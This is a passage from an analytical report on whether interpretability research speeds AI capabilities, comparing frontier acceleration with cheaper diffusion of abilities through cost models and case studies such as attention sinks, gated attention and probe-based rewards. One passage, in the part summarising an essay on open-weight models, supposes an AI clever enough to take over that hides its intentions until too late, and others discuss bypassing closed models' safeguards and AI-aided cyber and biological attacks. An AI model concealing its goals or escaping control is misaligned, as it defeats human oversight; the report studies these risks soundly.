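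Open-weight models depend on someone choosing to release them. MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that cheap models will approach the best ones even when each developer has to train its own. A summary of their work, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI: Why "Meek," Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance* (2026), describes a comparison between two developers that both start by spending $1,000 on training a model. One multiplies its budget by 3.6 every year, while the "meek" developer always spends $1,000.

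The argument relies on scaling laws, which relate the computing power used in training to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A simplified version is:

*L* = *L*₀ + *k*/*C*ˣ

Here *L* is the loss, *L*₀ is the part of it that no amount of computing can remove, *C* is the effective computing power, and *k* and *x* are constants. If *x* is 0.15, each doubling of *C* removes about a tenth of the remaining avoidable loss, so each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before.

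The meek developer gets more computing power each year without spending more. The MIT researchers assume that hardware doubles in power every two years and that better algorithms double effective computing power every eight months. Together, these gains multiply what $1,000 buys by about four each year. The rich developer gets the same gains and also increases its budget, so its effective computing power grows about 14-fold a year. With *x* at 0.15, the gap in loss is widest after about three and a half years. After a little over nine years, it has shrunk to half its peak, even though the rich developer is then spending about $170 million on each model.

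This holds only if both developers train on the same kind of data and better hardware and algorithms reach everyone. The second condition is doubtful when leading companies keep their methods secret. The gap could also widen again if someone found a new way of building models, or if synthetic data taught models skills that go beyond imitating people. Models with similar loss may still differ greatly in a particular skill. The researchers report convergence among commercial models as well, but the data are sparse, and scores on a popular knowledge test converge partly because no model can score above 100%.

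The misuse argument requires only that a developer with limited computing power cross the danger threshold, which it can do while remaining far behind the leader. In the model by Pilz and colleagues, abilities spread this way while the leaders stay ahead. Convergence matters more for defence, because people who defend computers with the best model lose much of their advantage if that model is barely better than a cheap one. The MIT researchers also trust their model less for contests, because a slight edge in performance can decide who wins, and the side whose computing power keeps growing might pull steadily further ahead.

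If models trained with little compute do catch up with the largest ones, governments cannot prevent misuse just by controlling who buys large numbers of chips. The MIT summary suggests that they may also need to regulate data, algorithms and new research, which would include an interpretability result that makes training cheaper.

### Which choices could lead to a first attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out the likely causes. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

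Casper explained the work to a Harvard newspaper in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). A major event is a terrorist attack that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some laws on frontier AI. One prediction is that a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

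If Casper and colleagues are right, a more capable frontier model adds little risk of terrorism while its safeguards are strong and its weights stay private. A loss-of-control researcher would still worry about that model. The terrorism risk grows when its developer, or another that reaches the same ability, releases a model with weak safeguards or publishes the weights.

The prediction gives misuse researchers reason to watch for interpretability findings that would help people get past a closed model's safeguards or make open-weight models more useful to attackers. A finding that improves only one company's closed model matters less at first, though its effects may spread later.

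The premise that some people would use AI for mass violence has some evidence behind it. Juelich (2026), who also co-wrote the Belfer Center study, reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the jihadist group Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and in its daily operations. These uses fall far short of causing an unprecedented disaster, so they support the premise about intentions more than the one about a threshold.

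### Whether AI is what attackers lack

Most would-be mass killers may fail for reasons that have little to do with the price of AI. A biological attack takes laboratory skill, equipment and materials, and a chatbot cannot supply a pathogen. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to change terrorism gradually, by making propaganda, recruitment and planning easier. In the formula, *s* may be so small that even a large rise in *N* hardly matters.

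The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts two studies. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest found that help from a language model made no statistically significant improvement in planning a biological attack. In December 2025, Brent and McKelvey of the RAND Corporation concluded that the models available at the time did increase the risk of biological weapons. The studies used different methods and measured different outcomes, so the second does not simply overturn the first. But models improved a great deal between the two studies, so a null result from 2024 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

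AI might also supply skill. Drexel and Withers, whose work *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* also cites, warned in 2024 that AI could help people work out why an experiment had failed, which would speed up attempts to acquire biological agents. A good AI adviser could therefore raise *s* for people who already have materials and a laboratory. It would help people without them much less, so controls on materials remain valuable however cheap AI becomes.

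The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, because software is both the tool and the target. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 supplied most of the skill an attacker would otherwise have needed. An attacker must still choose victims, lure them to a web page and avoid the police, but doesn't need anything comparable to a laboratory.

Some biological tools may never have been expensive to train. Heim and Pilz's example is a specialised model that predicts how viral proteins interact with their hosts and could help with bioweapons. A finding that makes frontier language models cheaper would do little to spread such a tool.

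### Defenders and the value of delay

Cheaper AI also helps defenders. A hospital or a volunteer software project can use an open-weight model to search its own code for flaws. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge this benefit, though they criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards. A finding that cuts costs therefore helps both attackers and defenders, and the net effect depends on which side uses it better.

Defenders do best when they get an ability first. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic at first gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which also has strong cyberattack abilities, so the defenders had a head start of about four months.

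Finding a flaw does not protect users until someone repairs it and they install the repair. The Firefox experiment shows that a published repair can give attackers the information they need to exploit the flaw while users wait for the update. Defenders who find more flaws can therefore create more opportunities for attackers, unless updates reach users faster.

In autumn 2026, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" strained emergency response teams. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took the strain as a sign that the system was working, because people and money were flowing into repairs. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read their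 statement as an admission that governments could no longer keep these abilities away from malicious users.

If society can use what Heim and Pilz call the "critical period" to adapt, the length of the lag matters as well as the final price. Suppose hospitals need six months to secure their software, and a dangerous ability will reach open-weight models seven months after the first closed model has it. A research finding that brings the open-weight model forward by two months turns their spare month into a month of exposure. Once the hospitals have secured their software, the ability does much less damage, even if it is very cheap to obtain.

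*Open Questions On Open Weights* takes this reasoning further. It argues that society must act in advance against an AI takeover, because a system clever enough to take over would hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it. Early attacks by criminals using open-weight models, by contrast, would serve as warnings, and governments could respond before the worst ones. On this view, restricting open-weight models before there is clear evidence of harm uses political effort that is needed more for preventing a takeover.

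However, a warning can only change what developers release next and how fast companies repair their software. The open-weight model used to cause the damage stays in circulation. Waiting is reasonable when early attacks are small and defenders can fix the weaknesses those attacks reveal. Much of cybersecurity meets these conditions, though even the first attack on a hospital or power grid could be severe.

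This account fits biology much less well. Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may strongly favour attackers, so that even defenders with better models could not protect against them adequately. The first successful attack might itself be catastrophic. A few extra months would then help little unless governments used them to restrict materials or prepare vaccines, and how many people could eventually afford the ability would matter more than when they got it. A finding that makes a model cheaper to run could be tolerable for hacking skills that defenders have had a year to prepare for, but unacceptable for help with a pathogen that nobody can yet treat.

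## One efficiency gain counted both ways

Suppose an interpretability team studies how language models learn and finds that part of the usual training is wasted. Applying the finding cuts the computing power needed to train an equally good model by a factor *g* of 1.2, so a training run that used to cost $120 million now costs $100 million. Someone who fears loss of control will ask how many days sooner this brings more capable systems, and someone who fears misuse will ask how many days sooner it makes existing abilities affordable.

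For the frontier, the relevant quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose the effective compute behind the best models grows tenfold a year. The finding multiplies it by 1.2 at once. Ordinary growth would have taken *t* years to do the same, where 10ᵗ = 1.2, so the frontier moves forward by:

ln *g* / ln 10 = 0.182 / 2.303 = 0.079 years, or about 29 days

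For diffusion, the relevant quantity is the cost of training a model with some fixed ability. Suppose this cost falls threefold a year. The finding divides it by 1.2 at once, so each actor can afford the ability sooner by:

ln *g* / ln 3 = 0.182 / 1.099 = 0.166 years, or about 61 days

Both growth rates are illustrative. The same efficiency gain brings diffusion forward by more time than it does the frontier, because the cost falls more slowly than the frontier rises.

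### The break-even ratio

Dividing the second result by the first removes *g*:

(ln *g* / ln 3) ÷ (ln *g* / ln 10) = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1

A finding that halved the cost of training would move the frontier forward by 110 days and diffusion by 230, so the ratio would still be 2.1. If a day of frontier acceleration does more than 2.1 times as much harm as a day of earlier diffusion, most of the harm from the finding comes from the frontier, and below that multiple most of it comes from diffusion.

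The two growth rates are related, because better software and cheaper chips reduce the cost of a fixed ability and also push the frontier forward. But the frontier also advances because the leading companies spend more on training every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. Chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year and training costs rise 3.5-fold, which multiply to about the same figure.

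The pace of software progress is much less certain. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that the computing needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. It covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, and only up to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) also covers later stages of training, and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

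Followers may reduce the compute needed to reach a given level faster than leaders improve their software, because followers can train on the output of the first model to reach that level. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, tracks the least training compute with which any model had reached a given score. Despite the title, its overall estimate is that this amount falls about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A critic in the comments thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but agreed that threefold a year was too low.

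Combining these estimates with Epoch AI's figures for compute and chips gives the following results for *g* = 1.2:

| Yearly gain from software | Frontier moves forward by | Diffusion moves forward by | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 29 days | 61 days | 2.1 |
| 3× | 25 days | 44 days | 1.8 |
| 10× | 17 days | 25 days | 1.4 |
| 10× at the frontier, 20× for followers | 17 days | 20 days | 1.2 |

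The illustrative rates therefore match the low end of Epoch AI's range. Faster software progress shortens both figures and brings the ratio closer to 1, because rising budgets then account for a smaller share of the frontier's growth. The ratio would fall below 1, to 0.8, if software improved threefold a year at the frontier and 20-fold for followers.

Benchmark scores imply slower progress at the frontier than the tenfold guess does. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that multiplying training compute by *g* adds about 6.5 × ln *g* points. A factor of 1.2 therefore adds 1.2 points, slightly more than the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.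 At 14 points a year, that moves the frontier forward by 31 days. But the estimate compares models of different ages. If the newer ones also had better software, some of the gain attributed to compute came from software, and the true effect of compute is smaller.

Compute growth may also have slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, the training compute of the best models had grown less than people had expected a year earlier. Slower growth would make each frontier figure in the table longer and each ratio smaller.

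### How many more actors

Knowing how many days earlier an ability spreads doesn't tell us how many people gain access to it. Suppose the number of organisations that can spend at least *b* dollars on training follows a power law, proportional to *b*⁻ᵃ. If the price of an ability falls by a factor of *g*, the number that can afford it rises by a factor of *g*ᵃ. A gain of 1.2 would then let 20% more organisations afford the ability if *a* is 1, and 44% more if *a* is 2.

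Both exponents are invented, but comparing them shows how much the increase depends on the distribution of budgets. If many small organisations can almost afford the price, a modest saving gives a large number of them access. The increase is also temporary in one sense, since the same organisations would have got access within 61 days anyway. A misuse researcher valuing a day of earlier diffusion should therefore ask how many organisations gain that day of access and how likely they are to do harm.

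### If someone else would have found it

So far the calculation treats the finding as a permanent addition to what developers know. If a rival would have discovered the same thing six months later, abilities that companies were going to reach during those six months still arrive up to 29 days early. But an ability they were going to reach in two years arrives no earlier, unless the head start led to other progress in the meantime.

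This matters more for loss of control than for misuse if systems that could escape correction are still years away but some dangerous abilities already exist. The price of those abilities keeps falling, so more actors can afford them every week. Actors who would have become able to afford them in the next six months get access up to 61 days early, although the rival's discovery makes no difference to those who become able to afford them later. If the leading companies already use the technique in secret, publication still brings diffusion forward by the full 61 days but hardly advances the frontier.

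*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that every frontier company regularly discovers efficiency gains, often of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and occasionally about 10x. An interpretability team that publishes a small gain is therefore probably giving the leading companies something they would soon have matched.

Efficiency gains also overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) combined a set of well-known improvements and found a total saving of 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the expected gain disappeared. If a new finding overlaps with existing techniques to the same degree, its 1.2-fold gain shrinks to about 1.13-fold. The frontier then moves forward by 19 days and diffusion by 41, and the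 ratio between them stays at 2.1.

### Gains that depend on scale

The break-even ratio is independent of *g* only if the finding saves the same proportion in large and small training runs. Suppose it saves a factor of 1.5 in the largest runs but only 1.1 in small ones. At the illustrative rates, this brings the frontier forward by 64 days and diffusion among small developers forward by 32. The break-even ratio falls to 0.5, so frontier acceleration does more total harm whenever a day of it does more than half as much harm as a day of earlier diffusion.

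On a graph of ability against the logarithm of training compute, a scale-independent gain shifts the whole line by the same amount, while a scale-dependent gain tilts it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a tilt can make the benefit larger at larger compute budgets. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found almost no sign of a tilt in past data, but later experiments have cast doubt on that finding.

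Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. Most innovations saved about the same proportion of compute at every model size, and together these reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. The savings from two others depended heavily on scale: the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. The transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that these two changes made up 88% of the total gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped companies with a lot of compute more than small ones.

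Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation goes about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and thinks that better training data, which the experiments did not test, may explain much of the progress. Still, the result gives misuse researchers some reassurance about improvements in basic network design, because people with small budgets may find it hard to benefit from them.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested individual techniques on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They measured each technique's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computing an unmodified model needs for the same result. A gain below 1 means that the technique made training less efficient. Two techniques that they classed as compute-dependent modify attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates words to each other. The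 gain from multi-query attention was 0.67 in the smaller model and 0.93 in the larger one, and the gain from sparse attention rose from 0.52 to 0.96.

Three other techniques, which they classed as compute-independent, gave less consistent gains than that label suggests. Layer normalisation keeps a network's activations in a steady range, rotary embeddings encode word order, and FlashAttention makes better use of a chip's memory. Together, the three techniques gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. If gains differed by that much between small developers and the frontier, the break-even ratio would rise to about 4.4, and such findings would mainly raise concerns about misuse.

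But two model sizes so close together, both tiny by current standards, cannot establish a trend. One result for the larger model is also odd, because sparse attention reached a clearly lower loss than the unmodified network, which should have meant a gain above 1.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, is more clearly a gain that mostly helps followers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities and needed 3% of its training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it does little to produce a model better than the larger one.

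An interpretability team may be unable to tell which kind of gain it has found. Most teams can afford to experiment only on small models, where a technique that would be valuable at the frontier can look useless or even harmful. A team that measures a 2% saving might be publishing a technique that would save the largest companies 20%, and only those companies could check.

### Cheaper running and automated research

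Now suppose the finding cuts the cost of running finished models by a factor of 1.2 but does not improve training. At first sight, this does not move the frontier forward at all. Its effect on diffusion depends on how fast the price of using a model is falling. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given performance on difficult tests falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of competition and cheaper chips. At that rate, the finding moves diffusion forward by 29 to 41 days.

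The frontier count does not stay at zero, because companies can then run more AI agents to do their research. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run finished models (inference) for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. They think inference was probably still a small part of research spending compared with staff and experiments, though no company has published the figures.

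In their model, if a company divides its research budget efficiently, a 1% increase in inference raises research effort by 1% times inference's share of that budget. With an invented share of 10%, running 20% more agents raises research effort by 1.8%. If software progress speeds up in proportion, a year of research then produces nearly an extra week of progress. With a share of 50%, it produces about five extra weeks. The frontier as a whole moves less than this because it also depends on chips and budgets.

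These figures may be too high, since research doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of agents. Experiments need their own computing power, and the difficulty of dividing up and recombining work could hold back even millions of virtual researchers, according to a July 2026 report described in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

The effect on the frontier also depends on whether progress builds on itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate even without more people or chips if each additional ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Using Anthropic engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which are probably too high, they calculate a gain of about 9% per point since early 2025. Below 15%, a head start in software shrinks over time, because better AI doesn't speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding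 improvements. Above 15%, the head start grows, and the 29 days in the original example would underestimate the effect on the frontier. The gain per point seems to be rising, so a finding that is harmless for the frontier today might not be in a year or two.

### Savings that companies reinvest

The figure of 29 days assumes that leading companies spend everything they save on larger training runs. If they reinvest a share *r* of the saving, effective compute rises by a factor of 1 + *r*(*g* − 1). If *r* is zero, they train the same models for less money and the frontier does not move. If *r* is one half, the frontier moves forward by 15 days. *r* can also exceed 1, because more efficient training makes a large run a better investment. If each dollar saved attracts another dollar of new spending, *r* is 2 and the frontier moves forward by 53 days, almost as far as diffusion.

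In a passage that Josephson quotes, Amodei says that companies put everything they save through efficiency gains into building smarter models, and that only their budgets limit them. In an essay on DeepSeek's efficient models, Epoch AI argues that better algorithms are likely to increase total spending on compute, as they have done so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, from November 2026, puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and in OpenAI's at threefold.

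This growth shows that efficiency gains have not led companies to cut their budgets, but it doesn't show that the gains caused the increase. Investors may have spent more because they expected AI to become more valuable. Reinvestment could also weaken. US spending on computers rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000 while computing got far cheaper, and then that share fell as the market became saturated. Epoch AI thinks spending on AI could follow the same path if AI remains roughly at chatbot level, but not if it can replace human workers in many jobs.

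If a finding makes training cheaper, a company that doesn't want a larger final run can still use the savings to test more ideas, which may advance the frontier later. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments.

### How frontier gains reach everyone else

New abilities in frontier models tend to appear in open-weight models within months. If that lag stays the same, an ability that arrives 29 days early in a closed model also arrives 29 days early in models that can be downloaded. Misuse researchers therefore have some reason to worry about gains that work only at large scale, even though small developers cannot use them for their own training.

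The lag may also change. At the illustrative rates, the original finding lets the leading companies reach a new ability 29 days sooner, and lets a developer with a fixed budget reach it 61 days sooner. The lag shrinks by 32 days, so society gets an earlier warning but has less time to prepare after it. If the followers' budgets grow as fast as the leaders', both groups gain 29 days and the lag stays the same.

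### Adding the two dangers together

Someone who is unsure which danger is greater can give each day a weight and add up the harm:

*H* = *p* × *L* × *F* + *q* × *M* × *D*

Here *F* is how many days sooner the frontier advances, and *D* is how many days sooner diffusion happens. *L* is the harm from one day of frontier acceleration if the argument about loss of control is right, and *p* is the probability that it is right. *M* and *q* are the corresponding figures for one day of earlier diffusion and the argument about misuse. The two probabilities need not add to one, because both dangers may be real. *M* should be net of the help that cheaper AI gives to defenders, and *L* should include any misuse that follows when the new abilities spread.

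Suppose Anna gives the loss-of-control argument a 30% chance of being right and the misuse argument 80%, but thinks a day at the frontier would do ten times as much harm as a day of diffusion. With *M* set to 1, the original finding scores 0.3 × 10 × 29 = 87 for the frontier and 0.8 × 1 × 61 = 49 for diffusion. Most of the expected harm comes from the frontier, even though she thinks the misuse argument is more likely to be right. Ben gives both arguments an 80% chance and thinks a day of each would do equal harm. His scores are 23 and 49, so most of the expected harm comes from diffusion.

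If a finding saves the same proportion of training compute at every scale, both *F* and *D* are proportional to ln *g*. Anna and Ben would then rank such findings in the same order, from the smallest saving to the largest. They disagree when a finding affects only one of the two counts. Anna would prefer a gain of 1.2 that works only in small training runs, and Ben would prefer one that works only in the largest.

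## What interpretability has given to AI capabilities so far

Several published improvements to AI models drew on research into what happens inside them. Some followed directly from the analysis, while engineers found others by trial and error and explained them afterwards. Almost all the tests used models much smaller than those at the frontier.

### Induction heads and cheaper language models

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads compare each token with earlier ones. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a type of attention head they called an induction head. When a token appears again, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and copies the token that followed it. If a novel has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" the next time it reads "Mrs". The researchers argued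 that this operation accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

Attention takes a lot of compute on long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this by carrying a running summary forward from token to token, but they used to predict text less well than transformers. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the work on induction heads to find out why. In one of their tests, a model sees a special symbol followed by a letter, then a string of other letters, then the symbol again, and has to recall the first letter. Attention solved this every time, while two existing state space models solved it 36% and 7% of the time.

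Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not remember what followed a particular token or compare tokens in different places. They designed a layer, H3, to do both, and it solved the test every time. They then trained small models on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the older state space models and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the transformer, and hybrids of this kind generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

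Interpretability clearly shaped H3, but the best result may have been possible without it. Fu and colleagues also added two attention layers to the older model that had scored 7% on the recall test. That hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.8, almost as good as the H3 hybrid's. Most of the advantage over the transformer therefore seems to come from mixing the two kinds of layer, which an engineer could have tried without knowing about induction heads.

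Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) replaced attention entirely in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They extended the recall tests, which they call "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and used them to guide the design. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute. On texts of 64,000 tokens, the Hyena operation ran 100 times as fast as an optimised version of attention. They wrote in their acknowledgements that the work would not have been possible without several things, including research on how transformers work inside.

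A 20% saving in training compute is a gain of *g* = 1.25. If the saving held in the largest training runs, it would bring the frontier forward by 35 days and diffusion by 74 days at the illustrative growth rates used earlier. But the language models that Poli and colleagues tested all had fewer than one billion parameters.

H3 and Hyena are both cases of spillover that reduces computation, most of all on long texts. Their influence on later products is hard to trace. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-Next also mixes layer types, with one attention layer for every three layers that need less computation, according to *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs*. But those three use a form of linear attention, a separate family of methods, so the resemblance doesn't prove that H3 led to Qwen3-Next.

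### Attention sinks

A language model stores information about every token it has read, so its memory use grows with the text. Storing this information for only the most recent tokens saves memory, but *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that the model fails as soon as the first tokens are dropped. When Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, read a book with only the latest 1,024 tokens stored, its perplexity was 5,158.

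Xiao and colleagues looked at the attention heads and found that most gave a large share of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever these were. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 brought perplexity down to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning.

The cause lies in the formula for attention. A head gives each token *i* a relevance score *xᵢ* and turns the scores into weights:

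*wᵢ* = exp(*xᵢ*) / (*s* + Σ exp(*xⱼ*))

In ordinary attention *s* is zero, so a head's weights always add up to one, even when no token is relevant. The first tokens tend to receive the weight in that case because all later tokens can attend to them. Xiao and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks.

StreamingLLM keeps the attention sinks and a window of recent text, and discards what lies between them. This let models run stably on texts of four million tokens without retraining, up to 22.2 times as fast as the only workable alternative, which recalculates the recent window for every new token. It doesn't let a model use more of the text, because the model can't access what has left the window. The method followed directly from examining the model's attention, and its contribution to capabilities was mainly to reduce the computation needed to process long texts.

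*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, reports that researchers first exploited attention sinks, then explained them, and since 2025 have increasingly tried to design models without them. One way is to make *s* greater than zero, so that the attention weights can add up to less than one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models in which each attention head learns its own *s*, and cites the work on attention sinks.

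In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team instead added a gate, which multiplies a head's output by learned values between zero and one that depend on the current token. The gate can bring the output of a head with nothing to contribute close to zero, so the head no longer needs a sink. The average share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76 and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. The gate added less than 2% to the running time.

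The gate helped most with texts longer than those used in training. Qiu and colleagues trained models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended their range to 128,000 with a standard technique. On RULER, a test of long-text ability, the model with the gate scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens, and the one without it scored 31.7. Before the extension, the two scored almost the same on texts within the trained range. The gate also improved perplexity much less in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on far more text, lowering it from 6.18 to 6.13.

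Interpretability played a smaller part here than in StreamingLLM. The Qwen team (Qiu and colleagues) compared more than 30 variants, kept the best one and then investigated why it worked. Olah called this kind of trial and error a formidable competitor to design based on understanding. But the team names as its closest predecessor a 2023 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, who had used gates to let attention heads "do nothing" in order to make models easier to compress. The team's own analysis also supports the idea that letting heads switch off matters. When the team limited the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could not close, the attention sink returned and slightly more than half of the gain in perplexity disappeared.

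The final version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports that the gate is part of Qwen3-Next, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that it is also in the attention layers of the later Qwen3.5. Qwen3-Next matches older models with 32 billion parameters on less than a tenth of their training compute, but that saving comes from the whole design, which uses only 3 billion of the model's 80 billion parameters at a time. Nobody has published the gate's share of the saving. If the gate accounted for a twentieth of a tenfold saving on a logarithmic scale (an invented share), it would bring the frontier forward by 18 days and diffusion forward by 38 days at the illustrative rates.

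The gate comes closer than any other publicly known result to a case of interpretability research advancing frontier language models, because a leading company could add it to its next model and get a slightly better one for the same money. It is uncertain whether the gate would help the very largest models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the original tests covered only models of up to 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and that companies now deploy different architectures on longer texts.

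### Register tokens and position encodings

Vision transformers cut an image into small patches and treat each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) started from a puzzle about DINOv2, an image model from Meta. DINOv2 performed well on most tasks, but one method for finding objects gave disappointing results with it, though the method had worked well with its predecessor.

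Darcet and colleagues found that about 2% of patches had activations roughly ten times as large as the others, mostly in plain areas of background. They studied these outliers with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from an activation. The probes identified the position of a normal patch 42% of the time, but that of an outlier only 23%. They were much better at recognising what the whole picture showed when they read outliers. On photographs of aircraft, a probe named the right type 79% of the time from a single outlier, compared with 17% from a normal patch. The researchers concluded that the model was storing information about the whole image in uninformative patches, and losing local detail in the process.

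"Vision Transformers Need Registers" added a few blank tokens, called registers, for the model to use for storage instead, and the outliers disappeared. DINOv2's score for dividing images into labelled regions rose from 46.6 to 47.9, and its score for finding objects in one standard collection rose from 35.3 to 55.4. OpenCLIP's score for finding objects fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

Of all these cases, this one has the clearest path from a diagnosis to a better model, though the diagnosis may have been partly wrong. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that engineers can add registers to a finished model without retraining it, and suggests that their main role may be to hold the large activations. Registers are still in use, and *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes four by default. They advanced the frontier in a narrow part of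 computer vision, and an image model that draws better outlines is still far from one that could escape human control.

Position encodings are the weakest case, because Potts gives no measured gain for the newer schemes. The schemes are in use, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models combine one of them with a stretching technique to handle 131,072 tokens. But they were not enough by themselves, since Xiao and colleagues reported that models with two of the newer schemes still failed on texts much longer than those they were trained on. If Potts is right that the schemes came from analysing transformers, this spillover removed a limit on how much text any transformer could read, which helped frontier developers as well as those behind them.

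### Goodfire's internal reward

In the cases above, researchers learned something about a model and engineers changed its design. Goodfire has instead used a model's activations directly as a training signal. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results, works best when a program can check the answers with little compute, as in mathematics. But checking a factual claim usually takes a strong model with web search.

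Prasad and colleagues had such a model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a sample of claims written by Gemma 3, a smaller model with 12 billion parameters. They then trained probes to predict the verdicts from Gemma's activations. Two probes find factual claims in the text and estimate whether each is false. When a claim looks doubtful, Gemma can keep, withdraw or correct it. Two more probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and these scores help determine the reward.

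The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, and its scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Each reward cost about a ninetieth as much as a check by Gemini would have. But only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the retrained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the text more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. For each correction, the system also had to write 32 candidates and use the probes to choose the best. Someone who ran the retrained model without the probes would lose most of the benefit.

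Interpretability was indispensable here because the rewards come from reading activations. The immediate spillover is cost-reducing, since one kind of training feedback becomes much cheaper. It could become frontier-advancing if probes can also reward skills that are hard to check, such as choosing promising experiments, though Prasad and colleagues tested only hallucinations. Goodfire says that it isn't trying to build superintelligence through AI that improves itself, but other companies can use the published method. Safety researchers disagree about whether anyone should train models on such signals.

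### More efficiency than new abilities

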